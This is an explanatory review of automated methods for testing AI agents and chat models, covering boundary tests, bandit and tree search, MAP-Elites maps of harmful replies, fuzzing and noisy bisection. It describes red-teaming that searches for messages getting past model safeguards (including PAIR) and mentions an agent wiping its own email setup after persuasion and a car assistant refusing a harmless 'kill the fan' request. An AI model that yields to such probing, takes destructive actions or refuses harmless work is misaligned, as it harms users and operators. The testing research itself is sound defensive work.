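Giving the language model a summary of the map did not work as well as using the map to place the tests. For three of the four agents, the model covered slightly fewer boundaries with the summary than without it. AgentEval seems to benefit from having to visit each point in turn rather than from having more information in the prompt. However, the comparison of confirmed faults showed that covering more boundaries did not reliably mean finding more faults.

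These counts are also a poor measure of how many boundaries the agents have. Fifty tests that each target one boundary can cover at most 50, and about 2% of the airline tests were invalid, so the highest possible count for the airline agent was about 49. AgentEval reached 46.0, so its tests rarely repeated each other. When Lin and colleagues later removed the limit on the number of tests in their own re-implementation of AgentEval, it wrote 90 tests for the airline agent and covered 71 boundaries that the agent's prompt, code or documents define.

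The researchers' list of documented behaviours for each agent is a better guide to what exploration missed. AgentEval's functional tests, which repeat workflows it has seen succeed, covered 72% to 95% of this list, depending on the agent. The limit on the number of tests may explain some of the missing coverage. Compared with exploring without guidance, the fixed schedule of early sessions slightly improved coverage for three agents and slightly reduced it for the shop.

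Exploring an agent, writing its boundary tests and running them took between 36 minutes and 1 hour 48 minutes on average. The process used about 6.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes) for the shop and 76 million for the bank. A developer could reasonably do this before a major release and rerun the saved tests more often.

### Collecting rules from the agent's replies

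AgentEval's map shows where the agent does something, but a language model still has to work out what the agent should do when the customer deviates from the usual route. Agents often explain their decisions, so some of the rules are in the conversations. AdaT² extracts these rules as statements, each giving one condition and what the agent should do when it holds. If the agent tells a customer that she can cancel her booking because it is in business class, AdaT² could write, "If a reservation is in business class, it can be cancelled."

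A language model reads the exploratory sessions one at a time and writes these statements. It words each one to cover a whole class of cases, such as all business-class reservations, and leaves out details that don't affect the rule, such as the price. AdaT² keeps the reply that supports each statement. It then writes a plain test from each statement, in which a customer meets the condition and the expected result is the stated behaviour.

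This works only if the agent usually describes its policy correctly. Sierra reports that the best model at the benchmark's release completed only about 25% of the banking tasks, which is some reason to doubt the bank agent's descriptions, although an agent can state a rule correctly and still fail to carry out the long series of actions that a task requires. When another language model compared the plain tests with the bank's documents and code, it judged 80.7% of them to be valid tests of a rule defined there, compared with 84.0% for the airline. Relying on the agent's replies therefore doesn't seem to have been much worse for the bank.

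Plain tests cover only the conditions that the agent has described. To test others, AdaT² combines each statement with a transformation instruction, which changes one thing about the test. Its catalogue of 91 instructions includes leaving out a required input, setting a number to zero, making two related inputs equal and approving only part of a proposed change. For the business-class rule, leaving out a required input might produce a test in which a customer asks to cancel but gives no reason. The agent should then ask for one.

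A transformed test can end up at a different boundary from the one in the statement. In one run, AdaT² started with the rule that the airline refunds the difference if a change of cabin makes the trip cheaper. The instruction was to approve only part of a proposed change. In the resulting test, a customer proposed moving two business-class flights to economy, approved the change for only the first, and asked whether that was possible. The correct answer is no, because every flight on a reservation must be in the same cabin class, so the test checked that rule instead of the refund rule.

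### Choosing 400 pairs from 11,466

For the shop, AdaT² had 126 statements to combine with its 91 instructions, giving 11,466 pairs. Its budget of 400 attempts was enough for about 3.5% of them. Many pairs also make no sense. For example, a rule about changing cabin class has no number to set to zero. AdaT² therefore needs a way to choose pairs that are likely to produce useful tests.

It chooses the statement first, and prefers one that differs from those it has already used. A language model converts each statement into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. Statements with similar meanings get similar lists, and a standard measure called cosine similarity gives 1 for lists that point in exactly the same direction. The novelty of a statement h is:

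v(h) = 1 − (highest cosine similarity between h and any statement that already has a transformed test)

If one unused statement has a similarity of 0.95 to its closest match and another has 0.30, their novelties are 0.05 and 0.70, and AdaT² selects the second. This helps it avoid testing the same rule repeatedly in different words.

Choosing the instruction is a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler who doesn't know the payouts of several slot machines and has to divide her coins between the one that has paid best so far and those she has hardly tried. AdaT² uses a version of Bayes-UCB, which Kaufmann, Cappe and Garivier introduced in *On Bayesian Upper Confidence Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2012). The method keeps a range of plausible values for each option's reward and picks the option whose range extends highest. An untried option has a wide range, so it gets a chance, and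 *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this as a form of optimism. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) explains that for yes/no outcomes the range comes from a Beta distribution, which is a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that narrows as results accumulate.

At attempt i, AdaT² gives each instruction k this score and chooses the highest:

f(k) = q(θ_k) × q(μ_k) × γ^m

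Here θ_k is the chance that the instruction applies to a statement, and μ_k is the average reward of the tests it produces. The reward is 1 if the agent passes the test, 0.5 if the verdict is inconclusive and 0 if the agent fails. For each of these two quantities, q is an optimistic estimate that exceeds the true value with probability 1 − 1/(i + 1). The last part penalises reuse, where m is the number of times AdaT² has already tried the instruction. Since γ = 0.5, each use halves the score.

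Suppose AdaT² is at its ninth attempt, so that the probability is 0.9, and that it started with no preference between instructions. Four of them might score as follows:

| Instruction | Results so far | q(θ) | q(μ) | Reuse penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| leave out a required input | applied twice, agent passed both | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| approve only part of a change | applied once, agent passed | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
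| set a number to zero | tried once, did not apply | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| make two inputs equal | not yet tried | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.81 |

AdaT² would try making two inputs equal. Without the reuse penalty, it would leave out a required input for a third time, with a score of 0.93. The penalty is so strong that this instruction, which has worked both times, scores below one that has never worked. In practice, AdaT² begins with values that already favour instructions that apply to many statements. Its most-used instruction accounted for about a third of all attempts.

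AdaT² rewards tests that the agent passes because it can't tell whether a failed test has exposed a fault in the agent or was simply a bad test, and Lin and colleagues found that tests the agent passed were valid more often. This makes AdaT² less likely to reuse an instruction that exposes real faults, but that doesn't seem to have done much harm. A human expert confirmed 12 runs in which AdaT²'s tests exposed a fault, and ten of them used transformed tests. Seven of those ten came from the shop's agent, however, so they may share a cause.

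### What AdaT² added

Lin and colleagues distinguish explicit boundaries, which the agent's prompt, tool code or knowledge base defines, from those that its language model infers from general knowledge. They wrote up to 150 plain tests and 150 transformed tests for each agent and counted the explicit boundaries:

| Agent | Covered by plain tests | Added by transformed tests | Total | Covered on both sides |
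|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 62 | 13 | 75 | 13 |
| Bank | 101 | 46 | 147 | 11 |
| Shop | 46 | 25 | 71 | 15 |
| Telephone company | 58 | 18 | 77 | 7 |

(The figures are medians of three counts, so they don't always add up exactly.)

The transformed tests therefore reached between 13 and 46 boundaries that the plain tests had missed. But they also roughly doubled the number of tests, and any additional tests might have produced some of the gain. Lin and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which a language model read the conversations and wrote boundary tests directly. It did at least as well as the plain tests when they compared equal numbers, but it stopped after 83 to 126 tests because the model found nothing more to test. The main advantage of statements and instructions may be that they continue to produce ideas for new tests after a simple prompt no longer does.

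AdaT²'s selection rule saves attempts mostly because it starts with estimates of which instructions tend to apply. To produce 50 transformed tests, AdaT² needed about 52 attempts for the airline and 53 for the shop, while choosing pairs at random took about 75 and 71. A version that kept the starting estimates but never learned from its results needed about 55 and 52. Learning may have improved the tests in other ways. Without it, the share of valid tests was 8 percentage points lower for the airline, but the difference for the shop was within the variation between runs.

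The last column of the table matters most for finding discontinuous boundaries. AdaT² tested both sides of only 7% to 21% of the explicit boundaries it covered. If a tester only checks that the agent cancels business-class bookings, she doesn't know whether it refuses economy bookings that fail every other condition. An agent that cancelled everything would pass her test. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that one-sided tests can't show whether the agent distinguishes the two sides, and leave this to future work.

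### Conditions that exploration misses

Neither program can detect a fault that doesn't show up in the conversation, such as a tool that pays the wrong refund while the agent reports the right one.

Exploration can also miss a condition because it never comes up. AdaT² held 24 exploratory sessions with each agent. If a rule has a 5% chance of coming up in each session, independently of the others, there is a 29% chance that it will never appear (0.95^24). The planner improves the odds by looking for behaviour that hasn't yet appeared, but it can only explore what the available accounts allow. For example, triggering the rule about partly flown trips requires a customer who has flown part of a trip, and a tester with only a chat window can't create one.

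The programs can also treat a mistake the agent makes during exploration as correct. Lin and colleagues warn that if the agent states a wrong value in an exploratory session, AgentEval's functional test will expect that value. The agent would then fail the test once somebody fixed the fault.

Both programs also start every session from the same initial state, which is simple in a benchmark but may be impossible on a live system. Once an airline has cancelled a real ticket, opening a new chat doesn't restore it. A company can give its tester a copy of the system with made-up customers, but an outside auditor may not be able to get one. The method also suits agents that follow recurring procedures. In open-ended work such as research, few activities may repeat between sessions, and the map may contain too little to guide the tests.

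All of these results come from closely related work. Five of the AdaT² paper's six authors also wrote the AgentEval paper, and Genesys, which sells customer-service software, helped fund both. Both studies used versions of the same benchmark and ran the agents on DeepSeek's V4 Flash model. The researchers relied mainly on language models to count the boundaries, with human checks on samples. They have promised to release their code and data once the papers are accepted, which would let others try the methods on agents of their own choice.

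## Searching widely for regions no one thought to test

Testers can learn the rules an agent states by talking to it, but some failures don't follow from any rule it states. The refund agent might respect its $100 limit for most customers but break it for those who are friendly and write the amount in words. No tester can try every such combination by hand, so researchers have written programs that generate tests and use each result to choose the next one.

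### The search loop

These programs all repeat four steps:

1. Propose an input, either at random or by changing an earlier one.
2. Run the agent on it in a fresh session.
3. Score the result.
4. Use the scores so far to choose which inputs to change next.

Random search leaves out the fourth step. AdaT² includes it, but learns to favour tests that the agent passes, whereas a search for failures favours inputs close to those the agent fails on.

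Anyone who builds such a program has to decide how to represent an input, because changing the letters of a request at random mostly produces gibberish. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, describe each request by a list of features. For an in-car assistant that recommends places to go, the features include the type of venue, the cuisine, the driver's politeness and any missing words. A language model turns a list such as "bar, Italian, rated 4, polite" into a sentence the driver might say. The program makes new requests by changing a feature or by swapping features between two requests. For example, swapping the cuisines in requests for an Italian restaurant rated 4 and a German bar rated 5 produces requests for a German restaurant rated 4 and an Italian bar rated 5.

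Even a short list of features gives far too many combinations to try. Another assistant, which controls a car's lights, windows and heating, had 18 features and about 1.87 billion combinations. Two hours of testing covered about 900 of them.

The search needs a score that separates tests that nearly failed from tests that passed easily. If the refund agent refuses both a $142 refund and a $900 one, both tests get the same pass/fail score, so the score can't direct the search toward either. The share of runs in which the agent approves the refund would be more informative. Sorokin and colleagues also tested chat models with harmful requests. During the search, a judge rated each reply from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), and they used pass/fail verdicts only afterwards to count the failures.

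The score also determines what the search will find. For the navigation assistant, part of the score was a weighted sum: 0.55 for relevance, 0.30 for brevity and 0.15 for a helpful follow-up question. Anything below 0.75 counted as a failure, so a perfectly relevant reply with a good follow-up question could score 0.70 and fail just for being very wordy. A car maker may well want to know about long-winded replies, but a reader who assumed that every failure was a wrong recommendation would think the assistant much worse than it was. Because the search targets low scores, it also collects any requests that the judge misreads.

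The program has to divide its runs between varying known failures and trying something new. Varying known failures is efficient if they lie in a failure region, but some failures can happen by chance. If every request had the same 5% chance of failing, 900 runs would produce about 45 failures, and the program would then vary those 45 requests even though they were no more likely to fail than the rest. Rerunning a failed request a few times before varying it helps to avoid this.

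### Filling a grid with MAP-Elites

One way to stop a search from spending its whole budget on a single weakness is to keep the strongest example found in each of many categories, instead of one overall best. This is called quality-diversity search, and its best-known method is MAP-Elites. Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, use a version that works like this:

1. Create a grid of empty cells, each standing for one kind of input.
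2. Take a set of starting inputs. For each one, work out which cell it belongs to, run the model and score the reply.
3. Store the input if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the input already there. Otherwise discard it.
4. Pick a stored input and change it in some way.
5. Find the new input's cell, run the model, score the reply and apply the rule in step 3.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the budget runs out, then return the grid.

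The refund tester could do a small version by hand. Her requests are all for more than $100, so the agent should refuse every one. She sorts them by the customer's tone and by whether the amount appears in digits, in words or not at all. The score is the share of ten runs in which the agent wrongly approves.

| Test | How she made it | Cell | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | starting request for $174 | neutral, digits | 0.1 | stored |
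| B | A, but angry | angry, digits | 0.3 | stored |
| C | A, with the amount in words | neutral, words | 0.0 | stored, because the cell is empty |
| D | C, but friendly | friendly, words | 0.4 | stored |
| E | B, with the amount lowered to $150 | angry, digits | 0.2 | discarded, because B scored higher |
| F | D, with a neutral tone and a mention of a gift receipt | neutral, words | 0.6 | replaces C |

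After six tests, the grid contains these scores:

| Tone | Digits | Words | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | empty | 0.4 (D) | empty |
| Neutral | 0.1 (A) | 0.6 (F) | empty |
| Angry | 0.3 (B) | empty | empty |

Test C never made the agent fail, and a search that kept only the highest-scoring request would have thrown it away. MAP-Elites kept it because nothing else was in its cell, and it led to D and then to F, the strongest failure. She can't conclude anything about the agent from the empty cells, since she hasn't tried any requests of those kinds.

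Each number is the highest score found in its cell, so the 0.6 doesn't mean that the agent approves 60% of neutral requests with the amount in words. Test C was a request of that kind, and the agent refused it every time.

### A map of failures in three chat models

Munshi and colleagues used MAP-Elites to map harmful replies from three chat models. The models answered single messages, without tools or a company policy, so the results don't measure how agents behave. The 25-by-25 grid had 625 cells. One axis measured how indirectly a message made its request, and the other how much authority its writer claimed. Two language models rated each reply from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm, and the highest rating became the score. For each model, the search started from 100 messages and ran for 15,000 iterations.

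| Model | Cells filled | Filled cells scoring above 0.5 | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 (94%) | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 (64%) | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Llama-3-8B failed across almost all of the explored area. GPT-OSS-20B failed mostly where requests were direct and claimed little or moderate authority, and along the edge where they claimed the most authority, with safe cells scattered among the failures. GPT-5-Mini had no failures by this measure. Munshi and colleagues conclude that failures form extended regions instead of isolated points.

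The maps may overstate how common failures are, because each cell shows only the worst reply found there. On Llama-3-8B, the search made about 38 attempts for every cell it filled. If only one message in ten scored above 0.5, wherever it was on the grid, a cell with 38 attempts would still have a 98% chance of containing at least one. Nearly the whole map would then show failures, even though the model had resisted 90% of the messages. The average score of 0.93 suggests that Llama-3-8B was weak, but the map can't show how often it failed.

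GPT-5-Mini's lack of failing cells also depends on the failure threshold of 0.5 that Munshi and colleagues chose. Its scores averaged 0.47 and never exceeded 0.50, so at least 70% of its filled cells must have scored above 0.4 and would have counted as failures at that lower threshold. The model was clearly safer than the other two, but comparing 370 failing cells with none exaggerates the difference.

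Some neighbouring cells had very different scores, and Munshi and colleagues suggest that small changes can flip GPT-OSS-20B between safe and harmful replies. The boundaries between these cells would be good candidates for discontinuities. But a cell could also score low because the search made few attempts there, or high because of one unlucky reply. A tester would have to run messages from both cells many times to find out whether the difference is real.

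To see what MAP-Elites added, Munshi and colleagues gave other methods the same 15,000 queries. On Llama-3-8B, random search filled only 33 cells, but 30 of them scored above 0.5, so its weakness was a lack of variety. A random search that spread its messages evenly over the grid would have been a stronger baseline. PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a message to get past another's safeguards, came close to MAP-Elites, with 291 failing cells against 370. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled far more of the grid than MAP-Elites (395 cells against 227) but found half as many failing cells (73 against 146), so filling more of the grid did not mean finding more failures.

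### More failures or more kinds of failure

Sorokin and colleagues make a broader comparison, which includes some assistants that act. They tested five systems: chat models that should refuse harmful requests, two navigation assistants and two assistants that control a car's functions. One assistant of each type was open-source and the other came from BMW, which part-funded the study and employs three of its four authors. The systems used eight language models between them, in 18 configurations. They report over a million tests, but 48 days of two-hour runs with about 900 tests each would come to roughly half that. Every test was a single request, and the researchers leave longer conversations to future work.

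Plain guided search kept a population of 20 requests. In each round it changed and recombined those with the worst scores, ran the new requests and kept the 20 most promising. Diversified search also kept an archive of the failures it had found and gave requests credit for differing from everything in it, so a request could be kept for failing badly, for being unusual, or for a mixture of the two. Each round also replaced some of the weaker requests with new ones. The greedier of two versions generated several candidates for each replacement and took the one furthest from the archive. Unlike MAP-Elites, diversified search needs no grid, because it measures distance by comparing the meanings of the texts.

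The table shows the results of that greedier version. Each entry gives the average number of failures found in two hours, followed by the share of all known kinds of failure they covered.

| System | Random search | Plain guided search | Diversified search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models | 77 (65%) | 207 (50%) | 120 (58%) |
| Navigation, open-source | 50 (82%) | 136 (75%) | 91 (86%) |
| Navigation, BMW | 125 (94%) | 196 (94%) | 147 (99%) |
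| Car control, open-source | 25 (54%) | 90 (47%) | 50 (50%) |

Plain guided search found between 1.6 and 3.6 times as many failures as random search on these four systems. BMW's car-control assistant was an exception, with diversified search averaging 147 failures and random search 144. Guided search had no significant advantage there with two of the three models. Sorokin and colleagues write in their summary that guided search found substantially more failures in nearly all configurations, but in their detailed results they claim a statistically significant difference only for the majority.

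They also tried covering arrays that included every combination of any four features. The arrays did about as well as random search on three of the systems in the table, but on the open-source car assistant they found 57 failures, more than twice as many as random search and slightly more than diversified search.

Diversified search found fewer failures than plain guided search but covered more kinds of failure on all five systems. Random search covered as many kinds as diversified search on average (78% each) and more on the chat models. To compare the methods fairly, Sorokin and colleagues counted the kinds in equal-sized samples of each method's failures, so the percentages measure how varied a given number of failures was, not how many kinds each method found in total. Plain guided search might have matched the other methods if the researchers had counted all its failures.

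A "kind" here means a group of failures with similar wording, though they may have different causes. A BMW engineer reviewed the groups for the company's car-control assistant, which ran on GPT-5, and merged them into six types. In the most common type, the assistant did only part of what the driver asked, especially when the driver asked for several changes at once. In another, it refused a harmless request to turn off a light, shut down the climate control and "kill the fan", probably because it interpreted "kill" as violent.

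The best search depends on what the tester wants to know. If she wants to know whether anything can make the refund agent pay more than $100, plain guided search is best because it concentrates on the most promising attempts. It also finds many similar failures, which help show how far a failure region extends. If the agent is about to go live and she has time to read 50 failures, she would learn more from varied ones than from similar ones, and diversified search is likely to produce them sooner than random search.

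Random search is still worth considering when runs need little compute and reading the results is the slow part. It is easy to build, and the failures it found were about as varied as those found by the other two methods. It is also the only one of the three that directly estimates how often the agent fails over the chosen features, since the other two deliberately search for failures.

### Tree search on benchmark questions

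Tree search records which earlier test each new test came from, so it can identify which lines of enquiry tend to produce failures. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used it to find questions that language models get wrong. The models only answered questions, so the results are not evidence about agents.

Each node of the tree is a question that the program, ProbeLLM, has already used, and its children are questions derived from it. To extend the tree broadly, ProbeLLM's Macro mode gives a language model a sample of the topics so far and prompts it to write a question about something else. To extend it locally, the Micro mode makes a small change to an existing question, such as replacing one name with another. The language model can search the web or run code to work out the correct answer, which matters because a wrong answer key would make a correct reply look like a failure.

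To decide which node to extend, ProbeLLM gives each candidate a score and picks the highest:

score = E/N + β × √(ln M / N)

Here N is the number of times the program has extended the node and E is the number of failures that resulted, so E/N is the node's failure rate so far. M is the number of visits to the node's parent. The second term is large for nodes that the program has hardly tried, and β sets how much this matters. Suppose a parent has had 12 visits, divided between two children:

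| Node | Tries | Failures | Failure rate | Score if β = 0.5 | Score if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.06 | 0.61 |

With β = 0.5, the program tries B again, because two attempts aren't enough to rule out that B is better than A. With β = 0.1, it stays with A. β therefore controls how the program divides its budget between known failures and new regions.

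Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM on 12 models, starting from the questions in five standard benchmarks. Between 31% and 90% of its questions produced errors, depending on the model and the benchmark. ProbeLLM was looking for difficult questions, so these figures don't measure the models' ordinary error rates. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 240 failures on the original benchmarks fell into four groups, while about the same number of failures ProbeLLM found fell into 19, which suggests that the search uncovered a wider variety of weaknesses. But more than a third of all the failures ProbeLLM found on this model didn't fit into any group. The main comparisons are with fixed benchmarks and two other automated methods, so they don't show how much a simple random search would have found.

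ProbeLLM also helps testers find boundaries by giving them pairs of similar inputs with different results. When it describes a group of failures, it takes some from the edge of the group and pairs each with the most similar question that the model answered correctly.

### Adaptive stress testing of a simulated driver

Engineers used tree search to test safety-critical systems before language models were common. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied it to a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. They searched for the most likely path to a failure, because some path almost always exists. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into your lane at the last moment, and no driving system could avoid the crash. Their search therefore scores a failure higher if it arises from ordinary events than if it requires a series of very unlikely ones.

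The same idea would help the refund tester, because a failure triggered by a friendly tone and a misspelt word will affect far more customers than one triggered only by five rare conditions at once.

Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, adapted the method to language models that make decisions. In their main test, the model drives a car on a simulated motorway, which makes it closer to an agent than a chat model is. At each moment it receives a description of the traffic and chooses to accelerate, slow down, change lane to the left or right, or carry on.

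The search freezes one moment and changes how the prompt describes it. It can remove any of four kinds of sensor reading (as long as one remains), add noise, shuffle the details, remove the worked examples, or tell the model to drive cautiously or aggressively. These options combine to give 15 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 240 settings. Each branch of the search tree adds another change.

The model answers five times at each setting, and one of the scores measures how much its choices vary. The score is 0 if all five choices are the same and 1 if all five are different. If the model accelerates three times, carries on once and changes lane once, the score is about 0.59. The score doesn't measure how dangerous the choices are, so a model that drove into the car in front all five times would score 0. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore also tried a score based on the simulator's own penalties for bad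 driving.

They compared searches of nearly all 240 settings with partial searches of about 60, on 20 traffic scenes for each model. The table shows the share of settings visited at which the model made at least three different choices:

| Model | Nearly all settings | About 60, long chains of changes | About 60, shorter chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| Dolphin 3.0 8B | 53% | 54% | 51% |
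| Qwen 3.0 8B | 24% | 18% | 27% |

The partial searches gave a similar picture with a quarter of the testing, and Chakraborty and colleagues conclude from this that they are efficient. But the searches found unstable settings about as often as those settings occur overall, and an effective search should find them more often. These figures alone therefore don't show that the search did better than picking 60 settings at random. Guiding the search may not have helped much because unstable settings were so common that almost any selection would include plenty of them.

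### Failures that lie behind many valid steps

A search can also stall because the failure is too hard to reach. Suppose an airline agent makes a mistake only after six steps of a booking, and one generated message in ten moves the conversation to the next step. If every wrong message ends the attempt, the search will need a million attempts on average to reach the mistake. Until then every attempt gets the same score, so the search has nothing to guide it. If it could resume from the last completed step, it would need only about 60 messages.

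Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *When Fuzzing Becomes Agentic*. Fuzzing is testing a program with large numbers of automatically varied inputs. They used a chess program with a planted fault that lets a player move a white knight off the edge of the board, which corrupts the program's memory. To trigger the fault, the player has to clear a path and bring the knight across the board in a series of legal moves, all typed in a strict format.

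Yin and colleagues built a tool called ASA-Fuzz to get further into the game. Language models first read the program's source code and select what to track, in this case the position of every piece. They add commands that print this information, then write functions that use it to propose legal moves. The search saves any sequence of moves that reaches a new position and continues from the most recently saved sequence, so it makes progress long before it finds a failure.

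They compared it with three existing tools, giving each the same starting inputs and two hours:

| Tool | Different board positions reached | Typical number of effective moves | Coverage of the program's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASA-Fuzz | over 100,000 | 25 | about 450 |
| Fuzz4All (a language model writes the inputs) | about 1,000 | 7 | about 300 |
| AFL++ (looks for new paths through the code) | under 1,000 | 3 | about 470 |
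| SGFuzz (tracks the program's state) | under 1,000 | 2 | not given |

The last column counts the different jumps between parts of the code that each tool's inputs triggered. AFL++ covered the most code of the four tools, slightly more than ASA-Fuzz, but it rarely got beyond the opening moves, so judging it by code coverage alone would overstate how thorough it was. It probably spent much of its time triggering different error messages.

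The comparison favours ASA-Fuzz in one respect, because it was built to find new board positions. It could also reach thousands of them by shuffling pawns without bringing the knight closer to the edge. The figures measure how far each tool got into the game, not whether it triggered the fault. The target was a single chess program, so the figures only illustrate a problem that agents may share.

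A tester could still borrow the idea of rewarding progress. The airline tester might give a test partial credit for getting the agent to ask for confirmation, and more for reaching an unusual state, such as a booking with one flight already changed. With access to the database, she can measure progress directly. With only a chat window, she would have to judge it from the agent's replies, and she could return to an earlier state only by replaying the messages that led to it, which may not have the same effect every time.

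### What the designer still has to choose

Automated search is good at finding failures when someone has thought of the general feature to test but not of the wording or combination that makes the system fail. Sorokin and colleagues had already decided to vary how much slang the requests contained. The search and the language model that wrote the requests then found a particular word that caused trouble, in the refused request to "kill the fan". Developers of automated tests often claim to find cases that nobody anticipated, and this example partly supports them, because people chose to test slang but would have been unlikely to think of that request.

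A search is much less likely to find a failure that depends on something outside its list. Sorokin and colleagues told the model that wrote their navigation requests to use at most 12 words, so the search could not show how the assistant handles long, rambling requests. Munshi and colleagues' grid has no axis for the language of a message, so their search would detect a weakness specific to Welsh only if a message in Welsh happened to turn up. ProbeLLM's broad mode is more open because it asks for topics unlike those it has covered, but it can only use questions whose answers the program can check.

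The score limits the search in the same way. Suppose the refund agent correctly refuses a $174 refund but also closes the customer's account. If the score only recorded whether the agent approved the refund, this run would get a perfect score and the search would move on. The score for the car-control assistants was better designed because it compared the final state of the whole car with the state the driver had asked for and penalised changes to anything she hadn't mentioned. The refund tester could likewise compare the customer's entire record before and after each run, which would catch many side effects she never thought to list.

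Most of these searches also vary only a single message or decision. None of those that were run on language models carried on a conversation, so they would have missed a failure like that of Ash, the agent that wiped its own email setup after some persuasion. A natural next step is to combine them with AgentEval's map of an agent's workflow, by following a known route to a decision and then varying the next few messages, but no results for this combination seem to exist yet.

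The tester can draw features from real traffic as well as from her own imagination. She might take 200 recent requests, have the agent handle them in a test system and read the failures. If several come from customers who mentioned an earlier refund, and none of her features covers that, she can add one that does and rerun the search.

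## Locating a boundary once two behaviours are known

A wide search gives the tester some requests that the agent handles correctly and others that it handles wrongly. If a request of one kind is similar to a request of the other, she can test requests in between to find where the behaviour changes.

### Halving the range

The tester knows that the agent approves most refunds of $110 and refuses most refunds of $174. She tests the agent 20 times on $142, the amount halfway between them. If the agent approves the refund in at least half of the runs, $142 becomes the new lower end of the range. Otherwise it becomes the new upper end. She repeats this with each new range until the two ends are a dollar apart. Programmers call this method bisection, or binary search.

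| Amount tested | Approvals in 20 runs | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $142 | 1 | $110 to $142 |
| $126 | 18 | $126 to $142 |
| $134 | 17 | $134 to $142 |
| $138 | 19 | $138 to $142 |
| $140 | 18 | $140 to $142 |
| $141 | 18 | $141 to $142 |

These six tests take 120 runs, while testing all 63 whole-dollar amounts between $110 and $174 would take 1,260. The saving grows with the range, because a range twice as wide needs only one more test. No method could guarantee an answer in fewer than six tests, because the drop could be in any of 64 places and five yes/no answers can distinguish only 2⁵ = 32. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) describes bisection as optimal in this sense.

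The agent gave approval in 90% of the runs at $141 and 5% at $142, so the change easily meets the tester's definition of a boundary (a total variation of at least 0.5 over at most $1). She should still run both amounts another 20 times, because she chose this pair for its results, and a pair chosen that way can look more different than it is.

### When chance misleads the search

If she had run each amount only once, the chance that all six results matched the agent's usual behaviour would have been only 56% (0.95 × 0.9⁵), because the agent refuses 10% of the time below the drop and approves 5% of the time above it. One misleading result is enough to make the search miss the drop, because bisection never returns to a half it has discarded. If the agent refused at $126, she would go on to test $118, $122, $124 and $125, probably get approvals, and conclude that the drop was between $125 and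 $126. Fresh runs at those two amounts would expose the mistake, since the agent approves most refunds at both.

Running each amount five times and taking the majority result raises the chance that all six turns are correct to 96%. She could therefore spend 30 runs on the search and 40 on confirming the last pair, for a total of 70.

In *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, Gretta and Price (2023) study the same problem with a row of biased coins. The coins are ordered by their chance of landing heads, and the aim is to find where that chance crosses a target such as 50%. In their experiments, a cleverer method beat plain repetition with at least 1,000 coins. With a billion coins, it needed 2.3 times fewer flips. They estimate that the better of two older methods, which looked better in theory, would beat repetition only with more than about 10 to the power of 100 billion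 coins. The refund tester has 65 amounts, so repetition is good enough.

Cleverer methods keep a probability for every possible location of the drop and update it after each run, instead of discarding half the range. Suppose all 64 places start equally likely and the agent refuses one request for $142. A refusal has a 95% chance if the drop is below $142 and a 10% chance if it is above, so the probability that the drop is below rises from 50% to about 90%. Later runs can correct a misleading one because no location's probability ever reaches zero. Gretta and Price quote a formula for the number of runs this approach needs. With 64 places and a tenth of runs misleading, the formula gives an average of about 25 runs to find the drop with 95% confidence. Testing six amounts five times each gives the same confidence but takes 30 runs.

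A gradual change is harder to locate. Chakraborty, Das and Magdon-Ismail (2012), in *Near-Optimal Target Learning With Stochastic Binary Signals*, point out that the chance of a misleading answer can approach one half as a search closes in on its target. If the refund agent's approval rate fell steadily from $110 to $174, it would be just under 48% at $142. The tester would need about 2,500 runs at that amount for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 50%. Bisection with 20 runs would still return two neighbouring amounts, although their true rates would differ by only 1.3 percentage points.

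She can detect this by looking at the number of approvals as well as the majority. If there is a single drop, almost every amount she tests will have close to 18 approvals or close to one. If the decline is steady, the first test at $142 has a 98% chance of giving between 5 and 14 approvals. A single drop would produce a count in that range at most about 1% of the time. If she gets a count in that range, she should test several amounts across the range of amounts and report how the approval rate falls.

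### When there is more than one boundary

Suppose the agent refuses all refunds above $141 except those from $155 to $164. The tester's search would still end at $141 and $142. After the first test, she tried only amounts below $142, so she has learned nothing about the 31 amounts from $143 to $173. If she assumed that the agent refused all of them, she would miss the ten that it wrongly approves.

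If an agent treats the two ends of a range differently, and no test result is misleading, bisection will find a place where the behaviour changes, though there may be others. If the agent treats both ends the same way, bisection can't start, and the range may contain no boundaries or several.

The remedy is to test a coarse grid of amounts. With a spacing of $8, the tester has to add $118, $150, $158 and $166 to the amounts she has already tried. The approvals at $158 would show at least one more boundary on each side, and she could locate each with three more tests. This grid will catch any exception that covers at least eight consecutive amounts, but it would miss one for exactly $160. If she suspects that the agent treats round numbers differently, she should test them separately.

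Graf and Thuot (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multiple Change Point Identification under Bandit Feedback*, use the same two stages and calculate what they cost. Their algorithm first tests grids of increasing fineness to find intervals that contain a jump, and then bisects each interval. If Δ is the size of a jump and s is its distance from the nearest other jump, the first stage needs a number of runs roughly proportional to:

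1 / (s × Δ²)

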